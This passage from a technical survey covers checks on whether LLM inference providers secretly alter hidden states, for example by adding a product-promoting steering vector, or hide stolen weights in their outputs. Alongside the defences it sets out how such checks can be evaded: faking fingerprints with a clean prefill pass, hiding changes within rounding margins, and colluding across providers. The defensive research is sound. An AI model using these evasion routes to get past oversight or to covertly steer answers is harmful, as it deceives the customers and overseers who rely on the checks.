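Real hidden states also vary with the subject of the text. In the formula that Fonseca Rivera and Africa use, μ is the expected state for the prompt. A verifier that doesn't re-run the model doesn't know this state, so it has to use an average over many prompts, and Σ then includes all the variation between topics. Researchers often make a steering vector by subtracting the activations for one kind of text from those for another. Honest hidden states vary in that direction too, so Σ⁻¹ gives it less weight. If v comes from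 text about the product, its effect may be hard to distinguish from the effect of an honest question about that product.

### Asking the model

Some models can report that a vector has been added to their activations. Anthropic announced experiments on this in October 2025 in *Signs of introspection in large language models*, and *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) describes the procedure. To get a vector for a concept, Lindsey recorded a Claude model's activations when the prompt asked about a certain word and subtracted the average for other words. He then added the vector to the hidden states at one layer while the model processed a prompt that explained that researchers might inject thoughts and asked whether it detected one.

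Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20 percent of trials when the concept vector was injected at twice its original length and at the best layer, about two-thirds of the way through the model. A trial counted as a success if the answer reported an injection before mentioning the concept and then named the concept correctly. The production models gave no false positives in 100 trials without an injection. Weak injections typically went unnoticed, and very strong ones produced garbled text. The model reported no random vectors until they were as long as a concept vector at strength 8, and it then reported only 9 of 100.

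The explanation in the prompt helped a lot. When Lindsey asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, it answered yes in 42 percent of trials with an injection, but also in 20 percent of trials without one. Only two of the 50 answers from trials with an injection seemed to reflect the injected concept.

A verifier can use a model's report that a concept was injected even if the model can't name the concept. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026), a Qwen and a Llama model often noticed an injection but guessed the wrong word, and gave no false alarms in 30 and 50 control trials. Macar, Yang and colleagues found in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) that detection depends heavily on which vector is added. Of their 500 concepts, 258 had a detection rate below 32 percent.

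### Training a model to notice

Training raises these detection rates. Fonseca Rivera and Africa fine-tuned seven open models to report added vectors, using 500 concepts at strengths from 0.5 to 16, where 1 is the vector's original length. Half of the training data was ordinary instruction-following examples, included to preserve the models' other abilities. They tested the models on 121 new concepts. Qwen 2.5 32B detected 95.5 percent of the injections, up from 7.9 percent before training. Llama 3 70B, which has 80 layers like the running example, improved from 1.7 to 86.9 percent with the vector added at layer 54. The smaller Llama 3 8B reached only 43.3 percent.

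None of the seven gave a false alarm in the main test, which had 125 clean trials. With so few trials, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 2.4 percent, which would be far too high for a service with millions of requests. In a separate test with Gemma 2 9B, which varied the position of the altered token, the false-alarm rate was 4 to 6 percent.

Detection depended on both the strength and the direction of the injected vector. Gemma detected 94 percent of injections at strength 2, 56 percent at strength 1, and none at strength 0.5. It caught 64 to 96 percent of vectors that pointed roughly the same way as those in its training, but at most 9 percent of equally long vectors that pointed elsewhere. It had learned to recognise a family of directions rather than abnormal activations in general. In the running example, if v belonged to that family, it would probably trigger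 a report at twice the original length of such vectors, but probably not at half.

The training also damaged the models. Gemma's score on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, fell from 82.8 to 13.0 percent. Scaling the fine-tuning to 70 percent strength raised the score to 66.5 percent but cut detection to 77 percent. After training, Qwen 2.5 32B complied with 23 percent of harmful requests even without steering, up from 1 percent. Detecting a vector also did not help a model resist it. In all five models tested, vectors that promoted a wrong answer succeeded more often after the training, by 4.3 to 25.4 percentage points.

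A customer who has paid for a particular model would presumably not accept these changes in exchange for tamper detection. The fine-tuned model has different weights, so it isn't the model the provider agreed to run. Each check also requires an extra question and a generated answer, which takes more compute than any of the numerical checks if the verifier does it for every request.

The table applies the checks to the running example. The middle rows assume that the verifier can see the hidden states around layer 45.

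| Check | What the verifier stores | Cost | Large v | Small v |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Range limits | Two numbers per layer | About 3 percent more running time in FT2 | Probably missed | Missed |
| Norm | Two numbers per layer | 8,192 multiplications per token and layer | Caught if honest lengths are steady | Missed |
| Similarity of successive layers | Two numbers per layer | About 25,000 multiplications per token and layer | Caught if honest similarity is steady | Missed |
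| Mahalanobis distance | 268 megabytes per layer | 67 million multiplications per token and layer | Caught in the simplified case | Missed |
| Model trained to report vectors | A fine-tuned copy of the weights | An extra question and answer per check | Depends on its direction | Probably missed |

### Random faults and deliberate changes

The good results against hardware faults don't carry over to an attacker. A random fault can occur anywhere, and in most places it does little harm. *Demystifying the Resilience of Large Language Model Inference* (Sun, Coalson and colleagues, 2025) reports injecting more than 13 million faults into language models, with an average performance loss of 2.28 percent and a worst case of 13.09 percent. Small errors from random faults rarely matter, so a detector can miss them and still prevent most of the damage. Ranger and FT2 also assume at most one fault per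 run.

The operator in the running example chose v for its effect on the answer, so a small v can matter much more than a random error of the same size. He can also add it at every token. FT2's reduction of 92.92 percent is an average over random bit flips, so it doesn't estimate the chance of catching him. An attacker who knows how an activation monitor works can adapt to evade it. None of these checks has a soundness guarantee, because a detection rate measured on a fixed set of test vectors does not bound the chance that a different vector goes undetected.

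### Who runs the detector

If the third host runs the detector, no one else can rely on the result, because the operator can run it on the hidden states from before he added v, or skip it and send a signed report that it found nothing abnormal. Asking the model whether its activations are abnormal has the same weakness, since the third host computes part of the answer.

The fourth host, if its operator is honest, is in a better position because it can test the hidden states it receives from layer 60 before using them. The third host therefore cannot show it one vector while feeding the model another. By then, layers 46 to 60 have processed the altered states, so the fourth host needs a reference distribution for layer 60 instead of layer 45, and v may stand out more or less there than it did at layer 45. If one provider runs all four hosts, the customer has no independent host to run this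 test.

These checks are most useful to an honest operator who wants to detect failing hardware or catch an intruder who hasn't reached the monitoring software. The operator can run a check that takes little compute on every request and order a replay only when the check finds something abnormal, much as TrainSDC does in training. A customer who distrusts the operator needs evidence that the operator cannot simply make up, such as fingerprints that the customer can compare with a trusted replay.

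## Comparing activation fingerprints with a trusted re-run

A fingerprint is a short summary of activations that the provider sends with its answer. The verifier replays the finished text on a machine it trusts, computes the same summary from its own activations, and compares the two. The comparison only has to allow for numerical noise, which makes it much stricter than an anomaly check.

### Why a replay costs less than the answer

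Suppose the model in the running example has 70 billion two-byte weights, or 140 gigabytes. If the hosts generate a 1,000-token answer for one user alone, their GPUs read all the weights from memory 1,000 times, once per token. A replay reads the weights once and applies each layer to the whole text at once.

Providers recover much of this lost time by decoding many users' answers in one batch, so each pass over the weights produces a token for each answer. Prefill is still faster. Karvonen and colleagues put its throughput at three to five times that of decoding. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) cites the same analysis for a range of three to ten. A replay should therefore take between a tenth and a third of the GPU time used to generate the answer.

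The verifier can also replay only a random sample of requests. Checking one request in 100 adds at most about a third of a percent to the total computation. If an operator tampers with 300 requests, the verifier then has a 95 percent chance of replaying at least one of them, though it would usually miss a single altered request.

Replaying even a small sample requires the model's weights and enough GPU memory to hold them, so this method suits customers of open-weight models and companies that want to check their own servers.

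### TOPLOC: the largest values in the last layer

*TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to make fingerprints small. A hidden state in Llama 3.1 8B has 4,096 two-byte numbers, so the last layer's hidden states for 32 tokens take up 262 kilobytes. TOPLOC samples these hidden states once every 32 tokens and keeps only the 128 numbers furthest from zero.

Large activations make better fingerprints because rounding disturbs them less. A small activation is often the difference between two nearly equal numbers, so a tiny rounding error can change it completely. Ong and colleagues compared honest runs of 2,000 prompts at the 2,048th generated token. The exponents, which give each number's rough size, agreed for 99.5 percent of the 128 largest activations but only 91.5 percent of all 4,096.

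Storing each number with its position would take six bytes, four of them for the position. TOPLOC avoids storing the positions by treating each position and its number as a point and drawing a curve through the points. Suppose the two largest numbers are 10 at position 3 and 16 at position 5. The line y = 3x + 1 passes through both points, so the provider sends only the coefficients 3 and 1. The verifier then finds the positions of the largest numbers in its own replay. If they are also 3 and 5, the formula gives 10 and 16. If the second position is 6 instead, the formula gives 19, which is unrelated to the real value there.

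With 128 points, the curve is a polynomial of degree 127, which has 128 coefficients of two bytes each. The calculation uses whole numbers that wrap around at a fixed limit, so it adds no rounding errors. The positions must remain distinct after a similar wrapping step, so the provider searches for a divisor that keeps them distinct. The divisor takes two more bytes, which brings the fingerprint to 258 bytes. In a test with Llama 2 13B, the provider took 0.26 milliseconds per token to produce the fingerprint.

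For each of the 128 positions, the verifier compares the exponents and, if they match, the mantissas, which hold the numbers' significant digits. For 16-bit runs, the fingerprint fails if more than 38 exponents differ, if the mantissas differ by more than 10 steps on average, or if their median difference exceeds 8 steps. A step is the smallest difference the format can represent.

Ong and colleagues report that these rules classified every case correctly. Honest runs on different GPUs and with different attention software had at most 28 mismatched exponents, while runs with another model had at least 125. They also tested hidden instructions added to the prompt. An instruction to advertise a vitamin supplement whenever the user asked about health produced at least 95 mismatches, and a short instruction to praise tacos produced at least 67.

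### What the perfect score covers

The perfect score is less impressive than it looks because Ong and colleagues chose the thresholds after examining the error statistics from these same experiments, and because nearly all the dishonest cases changed the activations drastically. The main test of numerical precision compared 32-bit with 16-bit arithmetic, but a provider trying to cut costs would probably use 8-bit or 4-bit formats. Ong and colleagues say that the margin between 8-bit and 16-bit inference was small, and that they might be able to separate the two reliably only if the provider and verifier use the same hardware and attention software.

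Karvonen and colleagues found that TOPLOC's single set of thresholds for all models fails to detect small deviations such as quantisation. But when they trained a separate classifier for each model on the differences TOPLOC measures between the fingerprint and the re-run, it detected 4-bit quantisation almost perfectly from a few tokens. The fingerprints therefore contain enough information to detect quantisation, and a verifier using TOPLOC should calibrate it for each model and hardware setup.

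The default thresholds would probably also miss a small v in the running example. Suppose v reaches the last layer without growing or shrinking, the provider computes the fingerprint from the altered states, and the numbers in an honest state roughly follow a normal distribution. The top 128 of 8,192 numbers are then at least 2.4 times the typical size. If v is 5 percent as long as the hidden state, it changes each of these 128 numbers by about 2 percent, or two to five mantissa steps. Up to about 25 exponents would also differ, because some numbers would drop out of the top 128 and others would cross a power of two. These differences are all within the limits. If v were as long as the hidden state, about half of the 128 positions would change, and the fingerprint would fail the check.

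### Activation-DiFR: a random projection

Activation-DiFR, which Karvonen and colleagues propose as an alternative, summarises the whole hidden state instead of its largest entries. The provider and the verifier use a shared random seed to generate the same matrix P, which has k rows and D columns. D is the length of the hidden state, and k is much smaller. The rows are perpendicular to one another and have length 1. If a is the provider's hidden state and â is the verifier's, the two fingerprints and the distance between them are

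f = P a, f̂ = P â

d = ‖f − f̂‖ = ‖P(a − â)‖

The Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma explains why such a short summary works. It states that a random projection can map any n points into k dimensions while preserving every distance between them to within a factor of 1 ± ε, apart from a common scale factor. The required k grows with log n / ε² and doesn't depend on D.

For a single difference vector δ = a − â, the average of ‖Pδ‖² is (k/D)‖δ‖². With D = 8,192 and k = 32, the provider sends 32 numbers instead of 8,192, and a difference shrinks about 16-fold in length. The shrunken length typically varies by about 12 percent from one random P to another. Noise from an honest run shrinks by the same factor, so if the noise is 1 percent as long as the hidden state and v is 5 percent, the altered run still gives a distance about five times the honest one.

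This reasoning assumes that the attacker chose v without knowing P. Since P has only 32 rows, a change in any of 8,160 independent directions leaves the fingerprint unchanged. A provider who knows the seed during the run could keep the total change at the last layer within those directions. The verifier could prevent this by revealing the seed only after the provider has committed to the hidden states, but the provider would then have to store the full states until the seed arrives.

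### How many tokens the verifier needs

Karvonen and colleagues tested Activation-DiFR and a token-based method, Token-DiFR, on Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-30B-A3B. They ran each model in nine configurations on 2,000 prompts, generating up to 512 tokens per prompt. They report about a million tokens per configuration, but their score tables list between 380,000 and 810,000. The reference configuration used 16-bit weights on an H200 GPU. Four others were also honest but used different GPUs, split the work differently or ran different inference software. The four dishonest configurations used 4-bit weights, a key-value cache in the 8-bit format FP8, a sampling temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0, and the wrong random seed, respectively.

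A classifier then scored batches of tokens to distinguish honest ones from dishonest ones. AUC is the chance that a random dishonest batch gets a higher score than a random honest one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The strict version of AUC counts only thresholds that flag at most 1 percent of honest batches. The table gives results for Qwen3-30B-A3B, the hardest of the three models.

| Deviation | Evidence | Tokens | AUC | Strict AUC |
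|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4-bit weights | Activations | 2 | 0.9997 | 0.985 |
| 4-bit weights | Activations | 4 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 4-bit weights | Tokens | 300 | 0.9993 | 0.977 |
| 4-bit weights | Tokens | 1,000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| FP8 cache | Activations | 16 | 1.000 | 0.998 |
| FP8 cache | Tokens | 3,000 | 0.998 | 0.930 |
| FP8 cache | Tokens | 10,000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Wrong seed | Activations | 16 | 0.867 | 0.506 |
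| Wrong seed | Tokens | 100 | 1.000 | 0.998 |

The headline claims, 2 tokens using activations and 300 using tokens, are based on the ordinary AUC. The strict figures are more useful to a verifier that must keep false accusations rare, and they require roughly twice as many activation samples and three times as many tokens. The ordinary AUC can also mislead. It was 0.867 for the wrong seed, even though the sampling seed doesn't affect the activations for a given text. The classifier was probably detecting hardware differences, because the dishonest runs all used one setup while the honest ones came from several.

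Comparing activations takes fewer samples than comparing tokens because activations differ slightly even when the provider and the verifier produce the same token. With 4-bit weights, Qwen3-30B-A3B still produced the verifier's token 93 percent of the time, and each of those matches provides almost no evidence in a token-based test.

Fingerprints need to be larger when the provider and verifier use different GPU types. To detect the FP8 cache with a strict AUC of 0.999 when both sides used H200s, Activation-DiFR needed 0.28 bytes per token and TOPLOC needed 0.56. When the provider used A100s and the verifier an H200, they needed 7.25 and 32 bytes per token. Even so, the fingerprints for a 1,000-token answer would take up only 7 to 32 kilobytes.

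A harder problem is deciding which differences to treat as honest. When Karvonen and colleagues ran Qwen3-30B-A3B with the same weights but used Hugging Face's software instead of vLLM, the average token-based score was 0.06, higher than the 0.05 they measured with 4-bit weights. They left the Hugging Face runs out of the honest pool for the main results, arguing that users should decide whether such differences are acceptable. If the verifier accepts them, it will miss many real deviations, and if it doesn't, it will flag some providers who are running the correct weights.

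### Other quantities to compare

LOGIC (Singh, Virga and colleagues, 2025) compares numbers closer to the output. According to Karvonen and colleagues, the provider reports the log-probabilities of the 20 most likely tokens at sampled positions, and the verifier compares them with those from a replay. LOGIC can therefore detect an altered hidden state only if the alteration changes those probabilities.

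A verifier without the model's weights can use a different kind of fingerprint. Sun, Li and colleagues (2024), in *SVIP*, have a trusted platform train several small networks around the specified model. The platform gives the user a secret, a string of 48 bits, and gives the provider only a vector derived from it. For each prompt, the protocol works like this:

1. The provider runs the model on the prompt and takes the last layer's hidden states.
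2. It passes them, together with the vector from the platform, through one of the small networks and returns the result, about 4 kilobytes.
3. The user passes that result through a second network, which tries to predict a label.
4. The user computes the correct label from the prompt and the secret with a third network, and accepts if the prediction is close enough.

The platform trains the predictor only on hidden states from the specified model, so it should fail on hidden states from any other model. The secret prevents the provider from working out the label. Without the secret, an attacker could skip running a language model and search directly for a vector that gives the right label. This attack succeeded 99.9 percent of the time.

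In the main tests with five models of 13 to 70 billion parameters, SVIP rejected 3.0 to 4.4 percent of honest responses and accepted at most 2.4 percent of responses from smaller models. The user's part of the check took under 0.01 seconds per prompt and used 1.4 gigabytes of memory. SVIP did worse on kinds of prompts that the platform had not trained on. On one such set, it rejected 16 percent of honest responses from Falcon-40B.

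Sun and colleagues suggest testing a provider on about 30 prompts before judging it. They calculate that an honest provider of Llama 3.1 70B would then fail with probability 1.7 × 10⁻⁴⁹, but they use a normal approximation that is inaccurate so far from the average. The exact binomial figure is about 10⁻¹⁶, and even that assumes that errors on different prompts are independent. They also found that a provider who collects several hundred responses under one secret can train a small model to imitate the large one well enough to pass more than half the time, so the platform has to change secrets regularly.

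For the running example, SVIP's main weakness is that its fingerprint covers only the prompt. The operator could leave the prompt's hidden states alone and start adding v once the first token of the answer appears. The main tests also used only much smaller models as substitutes, so they don't show whether SVIP would detect a small v added to the prompt's hidden states.

### Honest fingerprints for a steered answer

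Fingerprints that cover the whole answer have a more basic problem. A replay takes the text as given, and the clean model can process any text, including text it would never have generated.

Suppose one dishonest company runs all four hosts in the running example. It can generate an answer that favours the product by switching v on. Then it can switch v off, run the prompt and answer through the unaltered model in one prefill pass, and take the fingerprints from that pass. The verifier's replay runs the same pass, so it produces the same values apart from the noise expected between honest runs. TOPLOC, Activation-DiFR and LOGIC would all accept the steered answer, even if an employee had typed it by hand.

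The extra pass takes the company a tenth to a third of the normal GPU time, which is little to someone who wants to influence answers. Karvonen and colleagues argue that a cost-cutting provider gains nothing from this trick, because producing valid fingerprints requires running the full model. But Ong and colleagues acknowledge that a provider could write the answer with a small model and use the large one only for prefill. If the small model costs a tenth as much to run and the large model's prefill costs a quarter as much as its normal decoding, the provider spends 35 percent of what honest inference would cost, though it still needs enough memory for the large model.

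The trick is harder if only the third host is dishonest, because the fourth host can compute the fingerprint during generation from the altered states it receives. The verifier could also ask each host for a fingerprint of the hidden states it receives. If the fourth host's fingerprint is the first that does not match the replay, the error arose in layers 41 to 60 or on the link after them.

### Token-DiFR: making the random choice repeatable

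Token-DiFR closes this gap by checking how the provider chose each token. Sampling software generates its random numbers from a seed, and the same seed always gives the same sequence, so a verifier that knows the seed can repeat the draw.

Many inference engines, including vLLM, sample with the Gumbel-max trick. For each token i in the vocabulary, the model gives a score ℓ_i, and the software draws a random number g_i from the Gumbel distribution. It then picks the token with the highest value of

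z_i = ℓ_i + T g_i

where T is the temperature. The Gumbel distribution has exactly the shape needed for each token to win with the probability that the model assigns it. The verifier replays the text, regenerates the numbers g_i from the seed, and finds the token t̂ that it would have picked. If the provider claims t*, its score at that position is

δ = z_t̂ − z_t*

The score is zero if the two tokens are the same. Otherwise it measures how far the claimed token was from being chosen. Karvonen and colleagues cap very large scores so that a few outliers don't dominate the average.

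Suppose the model in the running example is about to name a product. The clean model gives a rival product a score of 5.0 and the favoured one 4.2, T is 1, and the seed gives the random numbers 0.3 and 0.5. The totals are 5.3 and 4.7, so an honest run names the rival. The vector v raises the favoured product's score to 5.7 and its total to 6.2, so the altered run names the favoured product. The verifier recomputes the clean totals and gets δ = 5.3 − 4.7 = 0.6. If rounding shifts each total by no more than 0.01, it can reverse a choice only when δ is at most 0.02.

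Running the clean model over the finished text no longer helps the provider, because the verifier checks the text itself. If every token matches the verifier's choice given the prompt and the preceding tokens, the answer is exactly what a clean run with that seed would have produced, so any changes to the hidden states had no effect on the text.

The provider must not be able to choose the seed, because it could then generate many honest answers with different seeds and send the one that most favors the product, and every token would pass. The customer can prevent this by choosing the seed for each request, which vLLM already allows. The verifier also has to know the provider's sampling code and settings. Karvonen and colleagues didn't test speculative decoding, a common speed-up in which a small model proposes tokens and the large model accepts or rejects them, but they outline a version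 for it that requires the provider to record how it arrived at each token.

In tests of Token-DiFR, more than 98 percent of tokens usually matched between honest runs that shared a seed. A simpler method, which doesn't require the seed, is to compute cross-entropy, a measure of how unlikely the tokens are on average according to the model. Quantisation raises cross-entropy slightly, but a provider can offset the increase by lowering the temperature. With the temperature at 0.89 for 4-bit weights, or 0.96 for the FP8 cache, detection by cross-entropy fell almost to chance, while Token-DiFR still worked.

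### Checking a provider that does not cooperate

Greedy decoding (temperature zero) needs no seed, so a customer can use it to check any provider of an open-weight model without the provider's help. In November 2025, Karvonen and colleagues sent 2,000 prompts at temperature zero to each of five companies serving Llama 3.1 8B and replayed the answers with 16-bit weights.

Groq's answers were close to the 16-bit reference and SiliconFlow's resembled an 8-bit model, as each advertised. Hyperbolic, Cerebras and DeepInfra had higher scores. Cerebras and DeepInfra were using an older conversation template, which probably accounted for much of the difference, so a high score shows a difference from the reference but doesn't prove cheating. A low score doesn't prove that a provider is honest either, because it could run the full model only for requests at temperature zero and a cheaper one for everything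 else.

### The same check against stolen weights

Rinberg and colleagues use seed-based checks to prevent an attacker who has taken over an inference server from smuggling out the model's weights by hiding them in ordinary-looking answers. As with steering, the attacker has to send some tokens that the clean model would not have drawn with the recorded seed.

In this design, a separate server logs every prompt, answer and seed, and an isolated verification server replays a random sample. For each token, the verifier estimates how likely an honest server, with its normal numerical noise, would be to produce that token from that seed, and flags tokens that are too unlikely. This lets a company that keeps its weights secret detect a compromised inference server, even if the intruder has privileged software access. But it works only if the logs and the verification server are secure and the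 intruder can't predict which answers will be replayed. The company's customers still have to trust the company to report the results truthfully.

Rinberg and colleagues also derive a bound on how much information an attacker can send without being flagged. If only M answers would pass the check for a given prompt and seed, the choice among them can carry at most log₂ M bits. With no check, each token from a vocabulary of 130,000 could carry about 17 bits. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, they report that the check reduces the information an attacker can send to less than 0.5 percent of what it would be without the check. They estimate that stealing a one-terabyte model would then take more than 200 days instead of about one. They give two figures for the false-alarm rate, 1 percent in the abstract and 0.01 percent in the list of contributions.

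Limiting how much data an attacker can hide protects much less against steering than against data theft. Suppose that in a 1,000-token answer, 20 positions allow two acceptable tokens and the others allow only one. The attacker can hide at most 20 bits, far too few to be useful for stealing a terabyte. But if one of those positions decides which product the answer recommends, the operator in the running example can steer the recommendation with a single bit.

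### Deliberate edits

The tests of these methods mostly concern quantisation, wrong models, changed prompts and sampling errors, and none of them adds a steering vector to the hidden states. The closest test is a bug simulated by Karvonen and colleagues, in which the software chose at random between the two most likely options for 1 percent of tokens. Token-DiFR detected the bug in Llama 3.1 8B with moderately sized batches. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, the average score failed to separate the buggy runs from honest ones on mixed GPUs, but a version that counted only the most extreme scores separated them perfectly using 10,000 tokens. A batch that size contains about 100 faulty draws, far more than an operator would need to change one recommendation.

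Published scores from honest runs suggest how well Token-DiFR would detect such an operator. For Llama 3.1 8B on an H200, 99.9 percent of honest tokens scored 0.12 or less, and 99.99 percent scored 1.93 or less. The steered product name in the earlier example scored 0.6, between these two thresholds. An honest 1,000-token answer would contain, on average, between 0.1 and 1 tokens with a score that high, so one such token is weak evidence of tampering. Ten in the same answer would be strong evidence, since an honest run would produce that many with a probability of at most about one in ten million if the outliers occur independently.

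## Running the computation twice and settling disagreements

A replay needs a machine the verifier trusts. A customer without one can send the same request to two providers and compare their answers. Comparing two texts takes almost no computation, so the customer needs neither a GPU nor the weights.

### Two copies, three copies, and more

Suppose provider A runs the 80-layer model honestly, while provider B's third host adds v. If both providers sample with the same seed and use kernels that fix the order of the sums, two honest answers match token for token. A difference then proves that at least one provider deviated, but the customer can't tell which. With a third copy, the customer can accept the majority answer, which is safe as long as at most one of the three providers is dishonest. Outvoting f dishonest providers takes 2f + 1 copies, so protecting against each additional one requires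 two more full runs.

Suppose 20 percent of the available providers are dishonest and would all return the same wrong answer. If the customer picks three at random, at least two are dishonest 10.4 percent of the time, and the wrong answer wins the vote. With five providers, the wrong answer wins 5.8 percent of the time. With seven, it still wins 3.3 percent of the time, and the customer pays seven times the price of a single run.

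### Copies that fail together

Those percentages assume that the providers are independent, which is hard for a customer to check. Two companies may rent GPUs from the same data centre or resell the output of the same machines. If A and B both send layers 41 to 60 to the same third host, both copies contain v and the answers match. Two operators can also take money from the same manufacturer and agree on v in advance. Even without any agreement, a bug in a widely used inference engine can produce the same error in both copies.

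If a shared component corrupts 1 percent of requests in every copy, adding more copies cannot bring the undetected share below 1 percent. Arun and colleagues acknowledge that their scheme needs a large pool of providers who are unlikely to collude or to suffer related faults, such as those caused by sharing a third-party data centre.

Choosing providers with different hardware and software makes them less likely to share bugs, but it also makes their answers harder to compare. Different engines add numbers in different orders, so even honest providers return different answers. A customer who requires identical answers encourages providers to use the same engine and settings, which makes them more likely to share bugs.

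### A referee who recomputes one step

Running two copies is much more useful if someone can work out which provider is wrong without re-running the model. Refereed delegation lets a referee do this, and the referee can be the customer, using a laptop. Ran Canetti, Ben Riva and Guy Rothblum developed the method for ordinary computer programs, and Arun and colleagues adapted it to neural networks in Verde.

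If two runs start from the same input but end with different outputs, their results must first differ at some step. Both runs have the same inputs at that step but produce different outputs, so the referee only has to recompute that one step.

To settle a disagreement, each provider describes its run as a list of operators, such as a matrix product, an addition or a softmax. Each operator's record contains its operation, the sources of its inputs, and the hashes of its inputs and outputs. A Merkle root over these records commits the provider to the whole list, so it can't change its account during the dispute.

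In the running example, v is active from the start, so the two runs already differ in the pass over the prompt. The referee bisects the layers of that pass, each time comparing the two runs' hashes of the hidden states at the midpoint of the disputed range.

| Round | Hidden states compared after layer | Do they match? | Layers still in dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | Yes | 41 to 80 |
| 2 | 60 | No | 41 to 60 |
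| 3 | 50 | No | 41 to 50 |
| 4 | 45 | No | 41 to 45 |
| 5 | 43 | Yes | 44 to 45 |
| 6 | 44 | Yes | 45 |

Six rounds are enough to find the layer here, and no layer needs more than seven, because seven halvings can search up to 2⁷ = 128 layers. If layer 45 consists of 20 operators, the same search inside the layer takes at most five rounds (2⁵ = 32), for a total of at most 12. If the machine's operator had switched v on partway through a 1,000-token answer, the referee would first have to find the right pass through the model, which takes up to ten more rounds.

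Verde replaces most of these rounds with longer messages. Arun and colleagues note that with fewer than about 100 checkpoints to compare, sending all of each provider's hashes at once is quicker. The same method works for the operators within a single pass, where 80 layers with 20 operators each give 1,600 hashes, or about 51 kilobytes.

The next step depends on how provider B accounts for v. If B listed an extra operator that adds v, its list doesn't match the agreed model, and the referee rejects it without doing any arithmetic. If B claimed a different weight as an input, A can prove with a few hashes that its own value belongs to the agreed weights. B's best remaining option is to list the correct operators and falsely claim that the last addition in layer 45 produced the altered hidden states. The referee then asks for the two inputs to that addition, checks them against the hashes that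 both providers accepted, and adds them. For a 500-token prompt, this takes about 4 million additions, compared with about 35 trillion multiplications for the whole pass.

The referee needs more computation to settle a dispute over a large matrix product. Arun and colleagues estimate that recomputing a single operator takes about a hundredth of the resources needed to run the model. The referee can also split a large operator into smaller ones and continue the search.

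### One honest provider is enough

An honest provider can't lose such a dispute, because its output at the contested step by definition matches the referee's, however many dishonest providers claim something else. The customer therefore needs only one of its chosen providers to be honest, rather than a majority. With 20 percent of the pool dishonest, as before, this greatly reduces the chance of accepting a wrong result.

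| Arrangement | The wrong answer can win if | Probability | Full runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three providers, majority vote | At least two are dishonest | 10.4% | 3 |
| Seven providers, majority vote | At least four are dishonest | 3.3% | 7 |
| Two providers and a referee | Both are dishonest | 4.0% | 2 |
| Three providers and a referee | All three are dishonest | 0.8% | 3 |

If every provider is dishonest, Verde still exposes all but one, and the referee accepts the last one's wrong answer. But if they all add the same v, their answers agree and no dispute arises.

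Verde also depends on exact reproducibility. Without it, two honest providers would differ at the first operator whose sums they ordered differently, and the referee would rule against whichever one rounded differently from the referee's own machine. Arun and colleagues use RepOps to prevent this. RepOps nearly doubled the inference time of Llama-3.1-8B, so two providers together would use about four times the machine time of one ordinary 32-bit run. RepOps also currently supports only one GPU per machine, so it could not handle the dispute traced above, where the model is spread across four hosts.

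### TAO: disputes with a margin for rounding

TAO keeps the search but doesn't require honest runs to match exactly, and it makes the second run optional. One provider runs the model and posts a commitment to the weights, the list of operators, the input and the output. Payment is held for a fixed period, during which anyone with the weights and a comparable GPU can re-run the request and challenge the result. If nobody challenges it, the result becomes final.

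In a dispute, the provider divides the model into slices. The challenger re-runs them and picks the first slice whose output differs from the provider's by more than the allowed thresholds. The two sides repeat the process within that slice until a single operator remains. Yao and colleagues calibrated the thresholds on real GPUs.

There are two ways to judge that operator. One uses a mathematical limit on how much rounding can distort a calculation. For a sum of n numbers x₁, …, xₙ, with exact total s and computed total ŝ, the limit is approximately

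|ŝ − s| ≤ (n − 1) u (|x₁| + … + |xₙ|)

where u is the largest relative error in one rounding step, about 6 × 10⁻⁸ in 32-bit arithmetic. This is the worst case, in which every rounding error points the same way. If the errors are independent and average zero, 4√(n − 1) can replace n − 1, and the limit then holds at least 99.93 percent of the time.

For the addition at the end of layer 45, n is 2, and the limit allows an error of roughly one part in 17 million. Practically any v that could influence an answer exceeds that limit, which settles the dispute. But an attacker who knows this would hide the change inside a matrix product, where each result is a sum of 8,192 terms. If the terms are random and about half are negative, their absolute values add up to about 70 times the typical size of the sum. The worst-case limit then allows an error of about 3.5 percent of a typical result, and the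 statistical version allows about 0.16 percent.

For the transformers they tested, Yao and colleagues found that measured differences between GPUs were 100 to 1,000 times smaller than the theoretical limits. The challenger can therefore call on a committee when the provider's result falls within the theoretical limit but still looks wrong. Each member recomputes the single operator, compares the result with the provider's using the calibrated thresholds, and votes. The committee needs little computing power, but most of its members must be honest, whereas TAO otherwise needs only one honest participant.

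### What Yao and colleagues tested

The evaluation covers the image classifier ResNet-152, the text models BERT-large and Qwen3-8B, and the image generator Stable Diffusion v1-5. Honest runs on 1,000 inputs triggered no disputes, but the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 0.3 percent.

The calibrated thresholds stopped all the attacks on Qwen3-8B described earlier, as well as those on BERT and ResNet. The theoretical limits did worse. On BERT, their worst-case version let through 58.6 percent of attacks on the easiest targets, while the statistical version let through none, so Yao and colleagues use the statistical version.

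None of this settles which token to choose when the top two have nearly equal scores and a change within the thresholds can reverse their order. Yao and colleagues suggest a tie-break rule that everyone agrees on in advance, such as using a hash of public data to choose among tokens whose scores are too close to separate. The operator in the running example could then no longer decide such cases directly, but could still try to move the favoured product into the group of near-ties or a rival out of it.

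The reported 0.3 percent added latency on Qwen3-8B comes only from turning on PyTorch's settings for deterministic execution, measured on 100 inputs. It excludes the added time from using 32-bit arithmetic where a provider would normally use 16-bit, and all the checking. A challenger has to run the model once to notice a problem. The dispute then took 11 to 13 rounds when the provider halved the disputed part each time, and required the challenger to do computation equal to another 0.39 to 1.24 forward passes. Dividing the disputed part into more slices reduces the number of rounds, and BERT needed about three with 12 slices.

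TAO's main saving is that most requests never get a second run. How safe that is depends on how often someone checks.

### VeriLLM: checking each block of layers separately

In VeriLLM, several verifiers recheck each request from the start. The scheduler uses a verifiable random function to select both the verifiers and the GPU owners who compute the answer. The function produces a number that nobody but the scheduler can predict, along with a proof that the scheduler didn't choose it freely.

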